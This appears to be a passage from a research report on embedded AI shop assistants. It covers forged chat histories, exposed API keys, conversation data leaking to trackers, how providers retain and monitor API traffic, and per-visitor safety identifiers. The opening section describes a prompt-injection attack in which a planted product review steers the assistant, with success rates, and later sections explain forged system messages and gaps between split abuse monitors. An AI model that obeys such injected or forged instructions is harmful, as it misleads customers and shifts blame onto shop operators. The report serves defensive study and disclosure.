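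The researchers also planted a product review that tried to make the assistant search for a rival brand and show the results to an innocent customer. This worked in 6–13% of attempts when the software passed the review to the model under the tool role, depending on the system prompt and on whether tags marked the text as data. It worked in 28–41% when the software added the review to the end of the system prompt. Larger models were often more vulnerable in that arrangement. The attack succeeded in 49 of 60 attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 and in none of 60 on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5. Kaya and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at following any instructions in a system prompt, including those a stranger put there.

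All 11 models are now old, so the percentages should not be read as rates for current ones. The attacks were also simple. The researchers wrote five versions of each and kept the most effective, so a determined attacker might have done better against the same models. The comparisons between roles are more durable than the percentages because they depend on how providers tell their models to treat each label.

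### Disclosures and fixes

In October 2024 the researchers warned the developers of all eight plugins that accepted altered histories. Four replied within three days. By December the developer of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its own servers and introduced stricter prompt templates that forbid programming, probably because users had reported real abuse. The developer of the second most popular, a WordPress plugin, replied that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". That plugin remained vulnerable but began to log a warning when it detected forged messages. The other developers did not respond or had not acted when the paper appeared. The seven plugins without a full fix were on about 5,700 sites in April 2025.

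The researchers also told the two largest developers about the danger from customer reviews, but neither acted on it. The paper proposes two cheap remedies. A program that uses a language model to find the customer-written parts of a page made one mistake across 30 pages from ten shops and cost about five cents a page. Rewriting the tool instructions to include explicit rules against misuse cut successful attacks by 40–75%. The conference reviewers pointed out that nobody had tested these defences against attackers who adapt to them.

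Altered histories have a more complete remedy, which is to store the conversation where the visitor cannot edit it. Software can also attach to each genuine message a code computed from a secret on the server, so that a changed message fails the check. The paper's third option was to let OpenAI store the history through a feature called Threads. OpenAI has since withdrawn Threads, and its *Assistants migration guide* gives August 26, 2026 as the day the service behind it closed. OpenAI directs developers to a successor, Conversations, but has no automatic tool for moving old threads, so plugins that used Threads needed new code to keep working.

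### Instructions that may not be the operator's

A model provider has to rely on the label attached to a message. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* tells developers that Claude treats a system message as coming from the application's operator and follows it over a conflicting user message. If a visitor to the skin-care shop's site forges such a message, the provider receives a request that makes it look as if the shop has decided to offer programming help. A reviewer at the provider could wrongly conclude that the shop authorised this use. If the forged instruction asks for something forbidden, the reviewer could blame the shop, and nothing in the shop's dashboard would prove otherwise.

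Claude has also become more open to this kind of forgery in one respect. According to AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages*, developers could once give Claude system instructions only in a single field at the top of the request, but Claude Opus 4.8 and the Claude 5 family also accept them partway through a conversation. An extra system message that would have caused an error in the 2025 tests can now be valid if it is in a permitted position. The tests predate this change, so they don't show how often a forged system message would now succeed.

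Better training cannot fully solve the problem. *IH-Challenge* (2026) offers a dataset for teaching advanced models to follow the ranking of roles, which should help when a visitor's message is labeled as a visitor's. But a model that follows the ranking perfectly will also follow a forged system message. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that when a text's style conflicts with its role label, models tend to go by the style. A customer review written like an operator's instruction may therefore gain some of an operator's authority even if the plugin labels it correctly.

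The API key is no better evidence of who sent a request. One plugin in Kaya and colleagues' study, used on more than 130 sites, connected to OpenAI directly from the visitor's browser, which exposed the site's key to anyone who looked. The developer only partly fixed this. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched the front pages of about 10 million websites, as recorded in September 2025, for exposed keys of all kinds. It found 181 working OpenAI keys on 256 sites, and 24% of these keys appeared in files that the page loaded from another company's domain. The study did not check which of the keys belonged to chat assistants. After the researchers sent warnings, the number of exposed OpenAI keys fell from 153 to 44 within two weeks, but many sites deleted the key from the page without cancelling it. Anyone who had already copied such a key could keep sending requests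 with any system prompt, and the provider would attribute them to the site.

Even a genuine instruction from the operator may cause harm. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* considers shops whose hidden instructions direct the assistant to exploit customers' vulnerabilities through fluent advice. It proposes an auditor that tries to detect this by chatting with the assistant. The auditor sees only the assistant's answers, whereas the model provider also receives the shop's instructions.

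## Network-traffic studies of who receives conversations

Kaya and colleagues tested who can add text to a conversation with an embedded assistant. Other researchers study who receives conversations by recording the traffic that leaves a visitor's browser. Most of these studies cover chatbot companies' own sites, such as ChatGPT's, rather than shops or universities that use another company's model. The recordings capture traffic only as far as the first server, so they cannot show whether a shop or plugin vendor forwards a message to a model provider.

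### How a traffic capture works

A researcher opens a test account under an invented name, types a scripted message and records every request the browser makes, including each request's web address, cookies and contents. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the browser has the unencrypted text. The researcher then searches the recording for details that could only have come from the test: the message, the title and web address of the chat, and the account's name, email and number.

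A simple text search would miss a good deal because scripts often compress or encode the data they send. Some also hash email addresses, which turns each address into a fixed-length code. The same address always produces the same code, so an advertising company that receives it from a shoe shop and later from a chatbot can tell that one person used both. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and colleagues decompressed the data and searched for each item in several encodings and as the output of 11 hash functions.

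A match proves that the text was being sent to another company's server, but not that the company kept or used it. The absence of a match is weaker evidence, since a script could send the text in an encoding that the researchers didn't search for.

### Twenty chatbots and one question about pregnancy

In April 2026, Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots. They used Chrome, which, unlike Safari and Firefox, does not block trackers by default. Seventeen of the chatbots sent data to at least one third party, and 47 outside companies received data in total. Advertising accounted for the largest share of the connections. SeaArt, an image and role-play service, contacted 13 advertising companies in a single session.

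Of the chatbots studied, only Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no third party. Gemini did send data to Google Analytics, but the researchers did not count that as a third party because Google owns both.

Fifteen chatbots passed on the chat's web address or identifier, and most of the data that left the browser did not contain the user's question. Common trackers report the current page's address by default, and chatbots usually give each conversation its own address. The address does not mention the topic of the chat, such as pregnancy, but it lets the recipient link later data to the same conversation. If the address opens without a login, the recipient could also read the whole conversation.

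A smaller study of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity focused mainly on that last danger. *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026), an announcement by the Spanish research institute IMDEA Networks, reports that Grok and Perplexity sent Meta's tracker the links to conversations that had weak access controls. Grok also exposed message text to TikTok through the preview information that a page supplies for social media, but only for conversations that a user had shared. The researchers called their findings preliminary and had no evidence that any tracking company had opened the links.

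Genspark, a search assistant, sent Google the whole pregnancy question by putting it in the web address of a Google map it displayed. Five chatbots put the question or a keyword from it in the page title. On Kimi, the title went to Google's advertising services, and on Claude and Manus it went to Intercom, which sells customer-support chat.

### Session replay

Some sites run session replay scripts, which copy a page's text and layout and log what the visitor does there. The site's owner can later watch a reconstruction of the visit, for example to see why people abandon a form. On a chatbot's page, the copied text includes the conversation.

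Four of the 20 chatbots used Microsoft Clarity, a session replay service. On Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, Clarity received the pregnancy question word for word, along with readable parts of the answer. According to Jazlan and colleagues, it also received the user's name and email because the page displayed them. The fourth chatbot, Microsoft's own Copilot, sent Clarity's reports to a Copilot address. Those reports contained message identifiers and the order of the messages but no readable conversation.

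On the writing tools ZenoChat and Writesonic, Bekos and colleagues saw Clarity collect the text of a question from the input box before the site had generated a title for the conversation.

Sites can avoid most of this by setting the replay tool to mask conversations and account details, or by keeping it off chat pages. The privacy policies of Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn each named some of the companies that receive data but left out Clarity.

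An ordinary shop could make the same mistake. If the skin-care shop runs session replay on its product pages and the chat box is part of the page instead of a separate frame, the replay script can read the eczema message unless the shop masks it.

### Support widgets that send a name before anyone types

Some chatbot companies use another company's chat widget for customer support. In the 20-chatbot study, the Claude and Mistral sites both had Intercom's widget. Anthropic and Mistral are the site operators for that widget and Intercom is the vendor, so these results are the closest in the study to the skin-care shop's situation.

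On both Claude and Mistral's site, the support-chat widget sent Intercom the user's name, email and internal account number as soon as the AI chat page loaded, even though the researchers had not opened the support chat. Mistral's also sent the name of the user's organisation. On Claude, the IMDEA researchers found that the widget also sent the address of the current page about every two minutes, whatever the user had chosen in the cookie banner.

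A support agent may need to know who is asking, but most visitors never ask for support. If the skin-care shop configured its widget the same way, the vendor would receive the name of every customer who logged in. If the widget also reported which page the customer was on, the vendor could learn that a particular person had been looking at eczema cream, even if they never typed a message.

Support companies can receive conversations too. Bekos and colleagues found that Intercom received the content of conversations on two education services, EduBrain and SciSpace. On SciSpace it also received the user's email.

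Evidence from ordinary websites is older. *An Empirical Assessment of Security and Privacy Risks of Web based-Chatbots* also examined the frames that the chat products loaded on the 13,515 sites in its count. About 95% of the cookies from Drift and 79% of those from HubSpot were for tracking. For Intercom, 53% were for tracking, analytics or advertising. The researchers found no cookies from LiveChat or Tidio. A frame does not protect against trackers that the chat vendor places inside it.

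The study also found Facebook's domain in the frames on 453 sites, but a domain in the code does not prove that data went there. For example, the third most common domain belonged to the web standards body W3C, whose address often appears in page code only as a label. The researchers did not search for visitors' messages. On 850 sites, the connection was unencrypted, so anyone on the network path could have read the chat.

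### Services for health, law and education

People may tell a specialised service more than they would tell a general chatbot. Bekos and colleagues studied 42 services, 17 of them specialised. Eight of the 17 sent conversation titles to trackers, and five sent the user's exact words, which in one health test began "I've been feeling really anxious and having trouble sleeping lately".

All eight also sent the user's email address to a tracking company, and on seven, one company received both the email and the conversation data. AI Lawyer put the title and email in the same request to Meta and to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. On some other services the two arrived separately, but a shared cookie or other identifier connected them. Without such an identifier, the company would have had to link them less reliably, for instance by comparing network addresses.

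Trackers received about 40% of all requests from the specialised services, compared with 22% from the 25 general ones. Among the specialised services, those for health had the lowest share of tracker requests containing a title, a question or an email address, at about 3%, compared with 9% for legal services and 24% for education. But SciSpace produced about four-fifths of the education total and AI Lawyer nearly all of the legal one, so the averages are a poor guide to each field. Most of the education and legal services that sent email addresses hashed them first, while the health service that sent them left them readable.

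To see what triggered each transfer, the researchers repeated parts of the test in a browser that logs every action a script takes. On all nine sites they examined this way, returning to an earlier conversation sent its title or the question to a third party. On six of them, submitting a question also triggered a transfer. On Writesonic, deleting a conversation sent its title to Google Analytics. You.com put the user's question in the page's web address, so every tracker that reported the address also received the question.

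Several of the companies said in their privacy notices that they did not sell or share data for targeted advertising, although advertising trackers on their sites were collecting conversation data. Bekos and colleagues think the companies may not have realised what the trackers could collect. The notices describe page views and clicks, which reveal much more on a site where the page title summarises a private question than on a news site.

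### Private modes and cookie banners

Seven of the 20 chatbots in *Tracking Conversations* had a private or temporary mode. In that mode, the researchers found no content or identity going to any third party. They counted 13 pairings between a chatbot and an outside domain, compared with 178 in normal chats.

The comparison makes private mode look a little better than it is. The 178 pairings come from all 20 chatbots, while the 13 come from only seven. The recordings of private chats also began when the private session started, so they missed the first loading of the site. Intercom's widget sends the user's name and email when the chat page loads, so a user who opens Claude normally and then switches to a private chat may already have been identified to Intercom. The IMDEA researchers told users in May that the transfers they had found happened with or without a private mode.

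Cookie banners offer only partial protection. In September 2026 the IMDEA group extended its work to nine chatbots. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports that some trackers started only after the user accepted non-essential cookies. But refusing them left 80.8% of third-party services active, according to *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026). Some of those services may be necessary, such as crash reporting, so the figure does not show how much advertising continued.

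### Why the studies disagree

The three larger studies tested many of the same chatbots within a few weeks of one another, but they used different procedures and definitions.

| | *Tracking Conversations* | Bekos and colleagues | Oliveira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 20 chatbot sites | 42 chatbot sites | Nine chatbot sites and eight Android apps |
| Conversation | One question | Two questions, then moving between the two chats | Health questions, with different account types |
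| Cookie banner | Not compared | Accepted | Ignored, refused and accepted |
| Trackers owned by the chatbot's own company | Not third parties | Not third parties | Third parties |
| Conversation data sent to third parties | 15 sent the chat's address or identifier; three sent readable text through session replay | 21 sent titles; nine sent exact questions | Six sites and three apps sent addresses, titles, questions or screenshots |

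Two of the studies seem to conflict because they define a third party differently. Oliveira and colleagues report that all nine of their chatbots contained a third-party advertising or tracking service, including Gemini and Meta AI, in which Jazlan and colleagues found none. Neither result is wrong. The narrower definition suits a user who wants to know whether data leaves Google, and the broader one is better for finding out whether an advertising business receives it.

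Another difference between the studies probably comes from when each team recorded the traffic. Bekos and colleagues report that DeepSeek, Kimi, Manus and PolyBuzz sent the user's email address to trackers, but Jazlan and colleagues saw none of the four send an email address. Bekos and colleagues recorded the sign-up form, where trackers often collect email addresses, while Jazlan and colleagues created their accounts before they started recording.

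The two studies differ on Claude and SeaArt. Jazlan and colleagues found a keyword from the question in the page title that Intercom received from Claude, but Bekos and colleagues do not list Claude among the 21 sites that send titles or questions. This may be because one study searched for single keywords and the other mainly for whole titles. SeaArt is also missing from the list, although Jazlan and colleagues had seen whole sentences from SeaArt reach Clarity only weeks earlier. The site may have changed its settings in between.

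Jazlan and colleagues write that Microsoft Clarity captured the user's email on Genspark, but their own summary table shows no email leaving Genspark, and Bekos and colleagues saw none either. The evidence that Genspark's users could be identified by email is therefore weaker than the evidence that their conversations reached Microsoft.

All these studies tested each setup only once or a few times, so they could easily have missed a tracker that a site loads for only some users.

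### How companies and regulators responded

ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers that were collecting conversation data before Bekos and colleagues submitted their paper. TheLawGPT changed a tracker's settings after the researchers contacted it. Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace passed the researchers' report to their teams, while Genspark and ChatOn only acknowledged receiving it. Perplexity dropped Meta's tracker in early April 2026, days after users sued. xAI, which makes Grok, had not replied to the IMDEA group when the group published its first results in May.

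The IMDEA group also informed data protection authorities, and Spain's has asked for an EU-level review, according to Rijo. The quick removals suggest that the chatbots could work without these trackers. They also mean a list of offending sites goes out of date within months.

### Assistants that visitors bring with them

A visitor may use a browser assistant without the site operator's knowledge. These assistants are extensions (small programs added to the browser) that summarise the open page or answer questions about it. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them on 20 websites, half of which required a login. They routed the browser's traffic through a program that could decrypt it, then asked each assistant to summarise a page and answer a question about it.

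The assistants sent page content to their vendors' servers, sometimes including content from a university health portal. Harpa collected the full page on all 20 sites, although according to its listing in Chrome's extension store it did not collect or sell user data. Merlin also collected what users had typed into forms, including a social security number on the US tax agency's refund page. It sent users' questions to Google Analytics.

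Other designs collected less. When asked for a summary, Perplexity's extension sent its server only the page's address. The server then fetched the page itself, so it could not access anything behind a login. Wiseone asked for permission on each new website.

If the customer with eczema asked such an extension to summarise the order page, the extension's vendor could receive the order and the delivery address. The shop would not have chosen that vendor and would have no contract with it.

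The researchers also tested what the assistants remembered. They revealed five facts about an invented user, a rich young man from Southern California who liked horses, and then asked yes-or-no questions about him. When the facts came up in searches, four assistants gave the expected answer to all five questions. However, two of the four had already answered yes to the questions about age and interests before the researchers revealed anything, so their later answers to those questions are weak evidence of memory.

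Nine of the ten assistants sent questions to the vendor's server first, so Vekaria and colleagues had to infer that the server then called a model. The browser's request to the vendor included the model's name, which supported the inference. The tenth, ChatGPT for Google, contacted ChatGPT directly from the browser through the user's own account.

### Custom GPTs and their privacy policies

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people can adapt for a task, such as writing a CV, without coding. Some can call outside services. For each service, the creator must list the data fields that ChatGPT may send and link to a privacy policy. Researchers can therefore compare the list with the policy without recording any traffic.

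In *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues classified 44,102 data fields from 5,286 custom GPTs. They started from lists that included one they collected in April 2024. They labelled 775 fields by hand and trained a small language model to classify the rest. About 35% of the fields asked for personal or sensitive information, and more than 5,000 could take in a user's whole message or conversation.

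The researchers then used software to extract the kinds of data that each privacy policy mentioned. They sorted the GPTs into three groups:

- **Complete (15%):** the policy mentioned every kind of personal data that the GPT could send.
- **Partial (43%):** the policy mentioned some of it or used vague terms such as "personal information".
- **Broken (38%):** there was no usable policy, or the policy mentioned none of the relevant data.

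The software could not process the remaining 4%, whose policies were not in English.

The 15% figure overstates disclosure, because 753 of the 792 GPTs with complete policies asked for no personal data and so had nothing to disclose. Only the other 39 asked for personal data and disclosed all of it. Some creators had linked to Google's general policy or to a Canadian government site instead of writing their own policy.

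The fields listed for a GPT show only what it can send. To check what GPTs actually send, the researchers set up three receiving services and talked to GPTs connected to them. A weather service received only the location the user had typed. A service with a field for the original message received the whole message, even though the field's description included an instruction to mask names and other sensitive details. With a CV service that listed many fields, the model tried to fill in every one from the user's message.

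The test suggests that if the skin-care shop's order-lookup tool has a field for the customer's message as well as one for the order number, the model may well copy the mention of eczema into the message field. Leaving that field out is safer than asking the model to remove health information.

### Seeing past the first server

Carrillo and colleagues could observe a transfer between servers because they owned the receiving server. In their test, data went from OpenAI's platform to an outside service, whereas a shop's request goes the other way, from the shop or vendor to the model provider. Kaya and colleagues saw requests to a model provider because the API key was their own. Both teams had to own one end of the connection, which an ordinary visitor does not.

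Many vendors publish a list of subprocessors, the companies they hire to handle personal data, and the model provider may be on it. In the EU, the customer with eczema can also ask the shop for a copy of their data and for information about who received it. The list or the shop's reply could identify a provider that a traffic recording cannot, but the list would not show which parts of a conversation the provider received.

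Trackers can also receive data through connections between servers. The IMDEA researchers read a configuration file that Claude's site sends to the browser. It indicated that, if the user accepted non-essential cookies, Anthropic's servers would forward records of the user's activity to 11 advertising and analytics services, including those of Meta, LinkedIn and TikTok. The researchers inferred this from the settings and did not see the data arrive. An ad blocker in the browser can't stop this forwarding, and a traffic capture that records only the browser's requests to outside companies would miss it.

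## What model providers record and can see by default

Visitors who record their own web traffic can see only what passes between their browser and the first server. The main public evidence of what happens to the data once it reaches a model provider is what the providers themselves publish. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each describe how long they keep text sent through their APIs, what they check it for and when their staff may read it. Nobody can tell from these policies whether a server actually deleted a message on the thirtieth day, and in a few places two pages from the same company contradict each other.

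### OpenAI's logs and stored conversations

When the skin-care shop's plugin sends OpenAI the message about order 4417, OpenAI can store copies in two kinds of storage. One is the abuse monitoring log, which OpenAI uses to enforce its rules. The log may contain the prompt, the reply and the output of OpenAI's classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmless or dangerous. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, but may keep them longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

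The other is application state, the data that a feature needs to work. How much OpenAI stores this way depends on which part of the API the plugin uses. Chat Completions, the older way of requesting a reply, generally stores no text. The newer Responses API keeps each response for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off, although OpenAI's summary table lists "None" for Responses and gives the 30 days only in a note underneath. The Conversations feature keeps the history until somebody deletes it. A plugin that moved its chats there after OpenAI closed Threads may therefore be storing the eczema message at OpenAI indefinitely.

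Plugins often resend the conversation history with each new question, so eczema mentioned in the first of five questions can appear in five logged requests. Those copies remain even if the shop deletes the chat from its own WordPress database.

OpenAI has not trained its models on API data since March 1, 2023, unless the customer opts in. The customer is the shop or the plugin vendor, so the visitor has no say in whether to opt in.

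Two arrangements reduce what OpenAI keeps, and both need its approval. Modified Abuse Monitoring removes the text from abuse logs but doesn't affect the storage of application state. Zero data retention (ZDR) also removes the text from those logs, and it forces storage off for Responses and Chat Completions.

| | Default | Modified Abuse Monitoring | ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in abuse logs | Up to 30 days | None | None |
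| Replies from the Responses API | At least 30 days, unless the developer turns storage off | Same as default | Not stored |
| Histories in the Conversations feature | Until deleted | Until deleted | Until deleted, because ZDR does not cover the feature |
| Images that may show child sexual abuse | Kept for manual review | Kept for manual review | Kept for manual review |

The check in the last row applies under every arrangement. OpenAI scans images and files when they arrive, and if the classifier suspects child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for human review. If a parent uploaded a photo of a child's rash and the classifier wrongly flagged it, a reviewer would see the photo even if the plugin vendor had ZDR.

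OpenAI offers some customers retention without human review, which implies that its staff may read the ordinary logs. Approved customers can also have their text stored in a chosen region, such as Europe, but this does not cover account details, usage statistics or other metadata.

A small shop with its own API key almost certainly uses the default settings. The vendor of a popular plugin is more likely to have asked for zero data retention (ZDR), but it then becomes responsible for ensuring that its users, who are visitors to thousands of sites it does not run, follow OpenAI's rules.

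### What Anthropic keeps when a classifier objects

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a similar default of deleting API inputs and outputs within 30 days. However, its developer page, *API and data retention*, describes conversation content as "not retained by default". The two may be compatible if the developer page refers only to storage for product features. A shop writing a privacy notice would be safer assuming 30 days.

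Anthropic keeps conversations much longer if its classifiers flag them as breaking its usage policy. It keeps their text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. After the text is deleted, a reviewer could still see that a conversation had been flagged, but not what the visitor had typed.

Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep a prompt and its reply for up to two years if its automated systems flag the conversation. Otherwise, it normally stores neither once it has returned the answer. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers, apparently including results for conversations whose text it did not keep. A shop that promises visitors "our AI provider stores nothing" would be wrong about any visitor whose question was flagged, even by mistake. OpenAI's ordinary ZDR has no general exception for flagged text, although OpenAI can tell a customer in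 writing that particular models no longer qualify for ZDR.

Anthropic also lets ZDR customers use two features that ZDR does not cover, so a customer can have data retained without noticing. Batch processing, which handles many requests at once, keeps data for 29 days. Uploaded files stay until someone deletes them or they reach an expiry date set by the customer. ZDR is also normally unavailable for Anthropic's most capable models, which have required 30 days' retention since June 2026.

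For those models, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that no employee can read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after it is flagged, and each access is recorded in a log the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic says it never trains models on retained API data without the customer's express permission.

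### Google's free and paid services

Google sells access to its Gemini models in two main ways. The simpler one, the Gemini API, keeps prompts, any added context and replies for 55 days, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. Authorised employees may assess text that Google's filters have flagged. Google uses these logs only to enforce its policies, not to train models. If the customer with eczema writes on December 1, the default retention period ends on December 31 at OpenAI and Anthropic and on January 25 at Google.

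The free version of the same API has different terms. According to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Google may use free customers' prompts and replies to improve its products, but not paying customers' text. This matters most in the own-key design. A shop owner who pastes a free key into a plugin could be giving Google wider rights over visitors' words than a paying competitor would, even though the two chat boxes would look the same.

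Larger businesses tend to use the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, part of Google Cloud. Google does not train on customers' data there without permission, but it keeps some of the data for limited periods. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that customers have to take specific steps to bring retention to zero, one of which concerns the logging of prompts for abuse monitoring. Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default for other companies' models on the platform.

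### Who monitors when a cloud company sells the model

The company that runs the model usually also checks for abuse, and on Bedrock that company is AWS. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for breaches of Amazon's terms and the model developers' terms. With most OpenAI models, when a classifier flags traffic, AWS keeps it for up to 30 days and runs further automated checks on it. With many older models, AWS keeps nothing. AWS gives Claude Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose text it does not retain, whatever setting the customer chooses.

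AWS does not pass retained text to the developers. If it suspects a violation, it emails the address on the customer's account and may suspend access if nobody answers. If a plugin vendor that serves 1,000 shops through Bedrock misses that email, all of those shops could lose their assistants.

In April 2026, AWS described its abuse detection on Bedrock as fully automated, with no human review, and said it might share anonymised classifier statistics with model developers. By October, AWS allowed human review for a few models, and its page no longer mentioned the statistics. Without those statistics, OpenAI or Anthropic may learn very little about how its models are misused on Bedrock.

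Microsoft monitors use of the models it hosts itself, including OpenAI's. Its software checks for recurring signs of abuse and may then select a sample of the customer's prompts and replies. Another AI model normally reviews the sample, without storing it, and people review it if necessary. Microsoft restricts human review to authorised employees, who can open only conversations that the system has flagged or that form part of a suspicious pattern. For services deployed in the European Economic Area, those employees are based there too.

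Microsoft's version of modified abuse monitoring ends both storage and human review for approved customers, though Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate. An approved customer can check that the ContentLogging setting in its account reads "false". This confirms only the setting, and visitors to the customer's website cannot check it themselves.

Claude is an exception on Microsoft's platform because Anthropic runs it. Microsoft still manages identity and billing, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn, its documentation and help site. Anthropic therefore holds the text of the conversations, while Microsoft knows which customer is paying for them.

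Google Cloud sells two versions of Claude, one in which Google processes the data and one in which Anthropic does. Google Cloud uses its own monitoring to enforce Anthropic's terms. The companies' pages conflict over the most capable Claude models. According to Google's page, customers must share prompts with Anthropic, but according to Anthropic's, the retained data stays in Google's environment. One of the pages may be out of date.

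Because monitoring is split this way, someone who misused OpenAI's models through three plugins, one connected to OpenAI, one to Bedrock and one to Microsoft, would leave traces with three separate monitors. None of them would see the whole pattern unless they shared information.

### A code for each visitor

The theory of the accountability horizon predicts that providers will tend to punish whole accounts if they see accounts and not websites. OpenAI's published rules support this prediction. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it began sorting requests to the model by risk. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model.

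A developer wrote in *API Policy Violation Warning*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that one or more of their app's thousands of public users had apparently broken OpenAI's rules. The developer had not been screening every message because screening slowed the app down, and feared that a fix would take more than 14 days. Another forum member suggested sending OpenAI a code for each user, so that OpenAI might be less likely to block the entire account.

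OpenAI now calls this code a safety identifier, and OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* explains that it replaced an earlier field named "user". At the skin-care shop it would work roughly as follows:

1. The shop or vendor makes a code for the visitor, for example by hashing an email address or customer number. For a visitor who has not logged in, OpenAI suggests the identifier of the current session.
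2. The software sends the code in the `safety_identifier` field of every request. The code does not carry over from one OpenAI interface to another, so a plugin with text and voice chat has to send it in both.
3. If OpenAI suspects the visitor of breaking its rules, it may hold back the reply while it runs further checks. If the checks fail, the visitor gets no text at all.
4. If OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the code. Later requests with that code return an error, while other visitors' requests still work.
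5. The shop or vendor has to stop the blocked visitor from coming back under a new account.

OpenAI can also attach the code to its notices. OpenAI's *Safety*, a technical reference, describes a record that contains an identifier and either a warning or a deactivation. A vendor that receives such a record can look up which visitor on which shop's site the code stands for, but OpenAI can't, as long as the vendor hashed something harder to guess than an email address.

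Similar rules apply to OpenAI's models with strong hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if an organisation sends no identifiers, suspicious activity can lead OpenAI to suspend the entire organisation temporarily. If it does send them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal within the seven days. Errors are harder to correct under the rules for GPT-5, since OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. The vendor could restore a wrongly blocked visitor's access by issuing a new identifier, but a careless vendor could also do this for a visitor whom OpenAI blocked with good reason.

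The codes are optional, but OpenAI recommends them more strongly where children may be at risk. Its *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to associate every upload with a user.

Anthropic has a comparable field, `metadata.user_id`, which it asks developers to fill with a hash or another opaque code. Anthropic says it may use the code to help detect abuse. Vercel forwards such codes to OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models, but its list of recipients does not include Google's Gemini models.

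Anthropic is also testing user profiles. A platform that builds on Claude can register each of its customers and then send the profile's number with every request it makes for them. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* distinguishes "application" profiles, which represent individual end users of the platform's product, from "passthrough" profiles, which represent companies to which the platform resells Claude. A profile can include a name, a country, a hashed email address, the date the customer signed up and whether the account is active.

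A plugin vendor's shops fall somewhere between the two kinds, because each shop is a company but buys a chat box rather than access to Claude. The vendor could put the shop's name in a profile. These profiles are the closest any of the three providers comes to a register of the businesses behind an account, but they fall short of one because almost everything in them is optional. Anthropic also does not verify the details, according to its *User Profiles*. It does provide a link to a verification portal, where the customer can apply for special permissions, such as for cybersecurity work.

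### Two hundred false alarms and five real cases

Identifiers are valuable mainly because classifiers make mistakes. As a hypothetical example, suppose a plugin vendor serves 1,000 sites through one account, and each site has 200 conversations a day. The provider's classifier flags every harmful conversation, which is an optimistic assumption, but it also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 200 a day. On one day, a single visitor has five conversations asking for help with a computer virus.

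The vendor sends about 200,000 conversations, so the classifier raises about 200 false flags and five true ones. A reviewer would have to open about 41 flagged conversations for each real case, and could not tell from the requests that the five real cases came from one person. The provider could read all 205, intruding on the privacy of about 200 innocent people, or ignore them, or warn the vendor that something is wrong somewhere on its 1,000 sites.

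If the vendor sends identifiers, the provider can sort the flags by visitor. Most harmless visitors who are flagged will have only one flag. If the classifier's errors were independent, the chance of it flagging all five of a harmless visitor's conversations would be 0.001 to the fifth power, or one in a thousand trillion. Five flags under one identifier are therefore worth reviewing first.

Several flags under one identifier do not prove misuse, because the classifier's errors are not really independent. A professional security tester may set off the same classifier every time for the same innocent reason. The identifier links the flags, but a person still has to read them or ask the vendor for an explanation.

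A code for each site would work almost as well if the visitor stayed on one site. Each site would receive an average of one false flag every five days. If errors were independent, one of the 1,000 sites would receive five or more in a day only about once every 15 months. In practice, errors may not be independent, and the retailer of BB guns and cleaners that Hopkins and colleagues describe might have such a day every week.

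All of this depends on each visitor keeping the same code. OpenAI advises developers to generally require users to register and log in, but that suits an app better than a chat box on a public page, since few people log in to ask a shop about a cream. If the vendor uses session identifiers and the visitor opens a new private window for each conversation, the five flags arrive under five codes and look like five more false alarms. A vendor that hashes each shop's own customer numbers will also give the same person a different code on every site.

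Vendors can do some of the checking themselves. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that scores text for harmful content and does not keep the text. A vendor that ran every message through it would know which shop and visitor each score belonged to. This would add the delay that the developer on the forum wanted to avoid.

### Sorting conversations by subject

A provider can also analyse its traffic in bulk to learn which subjects people discuss, rather than to find suspicious users. Anthropic described the best-known system for this, Clio, in December 2024. Clio uses a Claude model to summarise each conversation without personal details. It then groups similar summaries, has a model name each group, and arranges the groups from broad subjects to narrow ones. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size.

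Anthropic's first large study with Clio covered a million conversations on its consumer service, where programming was the most common use. Clio also revealed a network of accounts using similar prompts to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier that judged conversations one at a time would have missed the network.

The consumer service is very different from a shop's chat box, but Anthropic has since applied the same kind of analysis to business traffic. Its Economic Index report of September 2025 sorted a sample of API requests by task and found that in 77% of them the customer delegated a task to the model with little back-and-forth. Anthropic's *Commercial Customers*, an index of help pages for businesses, includes an article on Clio. Where the contract allows it, Anthropic may also anonymise a business customer's data for research or statistics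 and keep it beyond the usual period.

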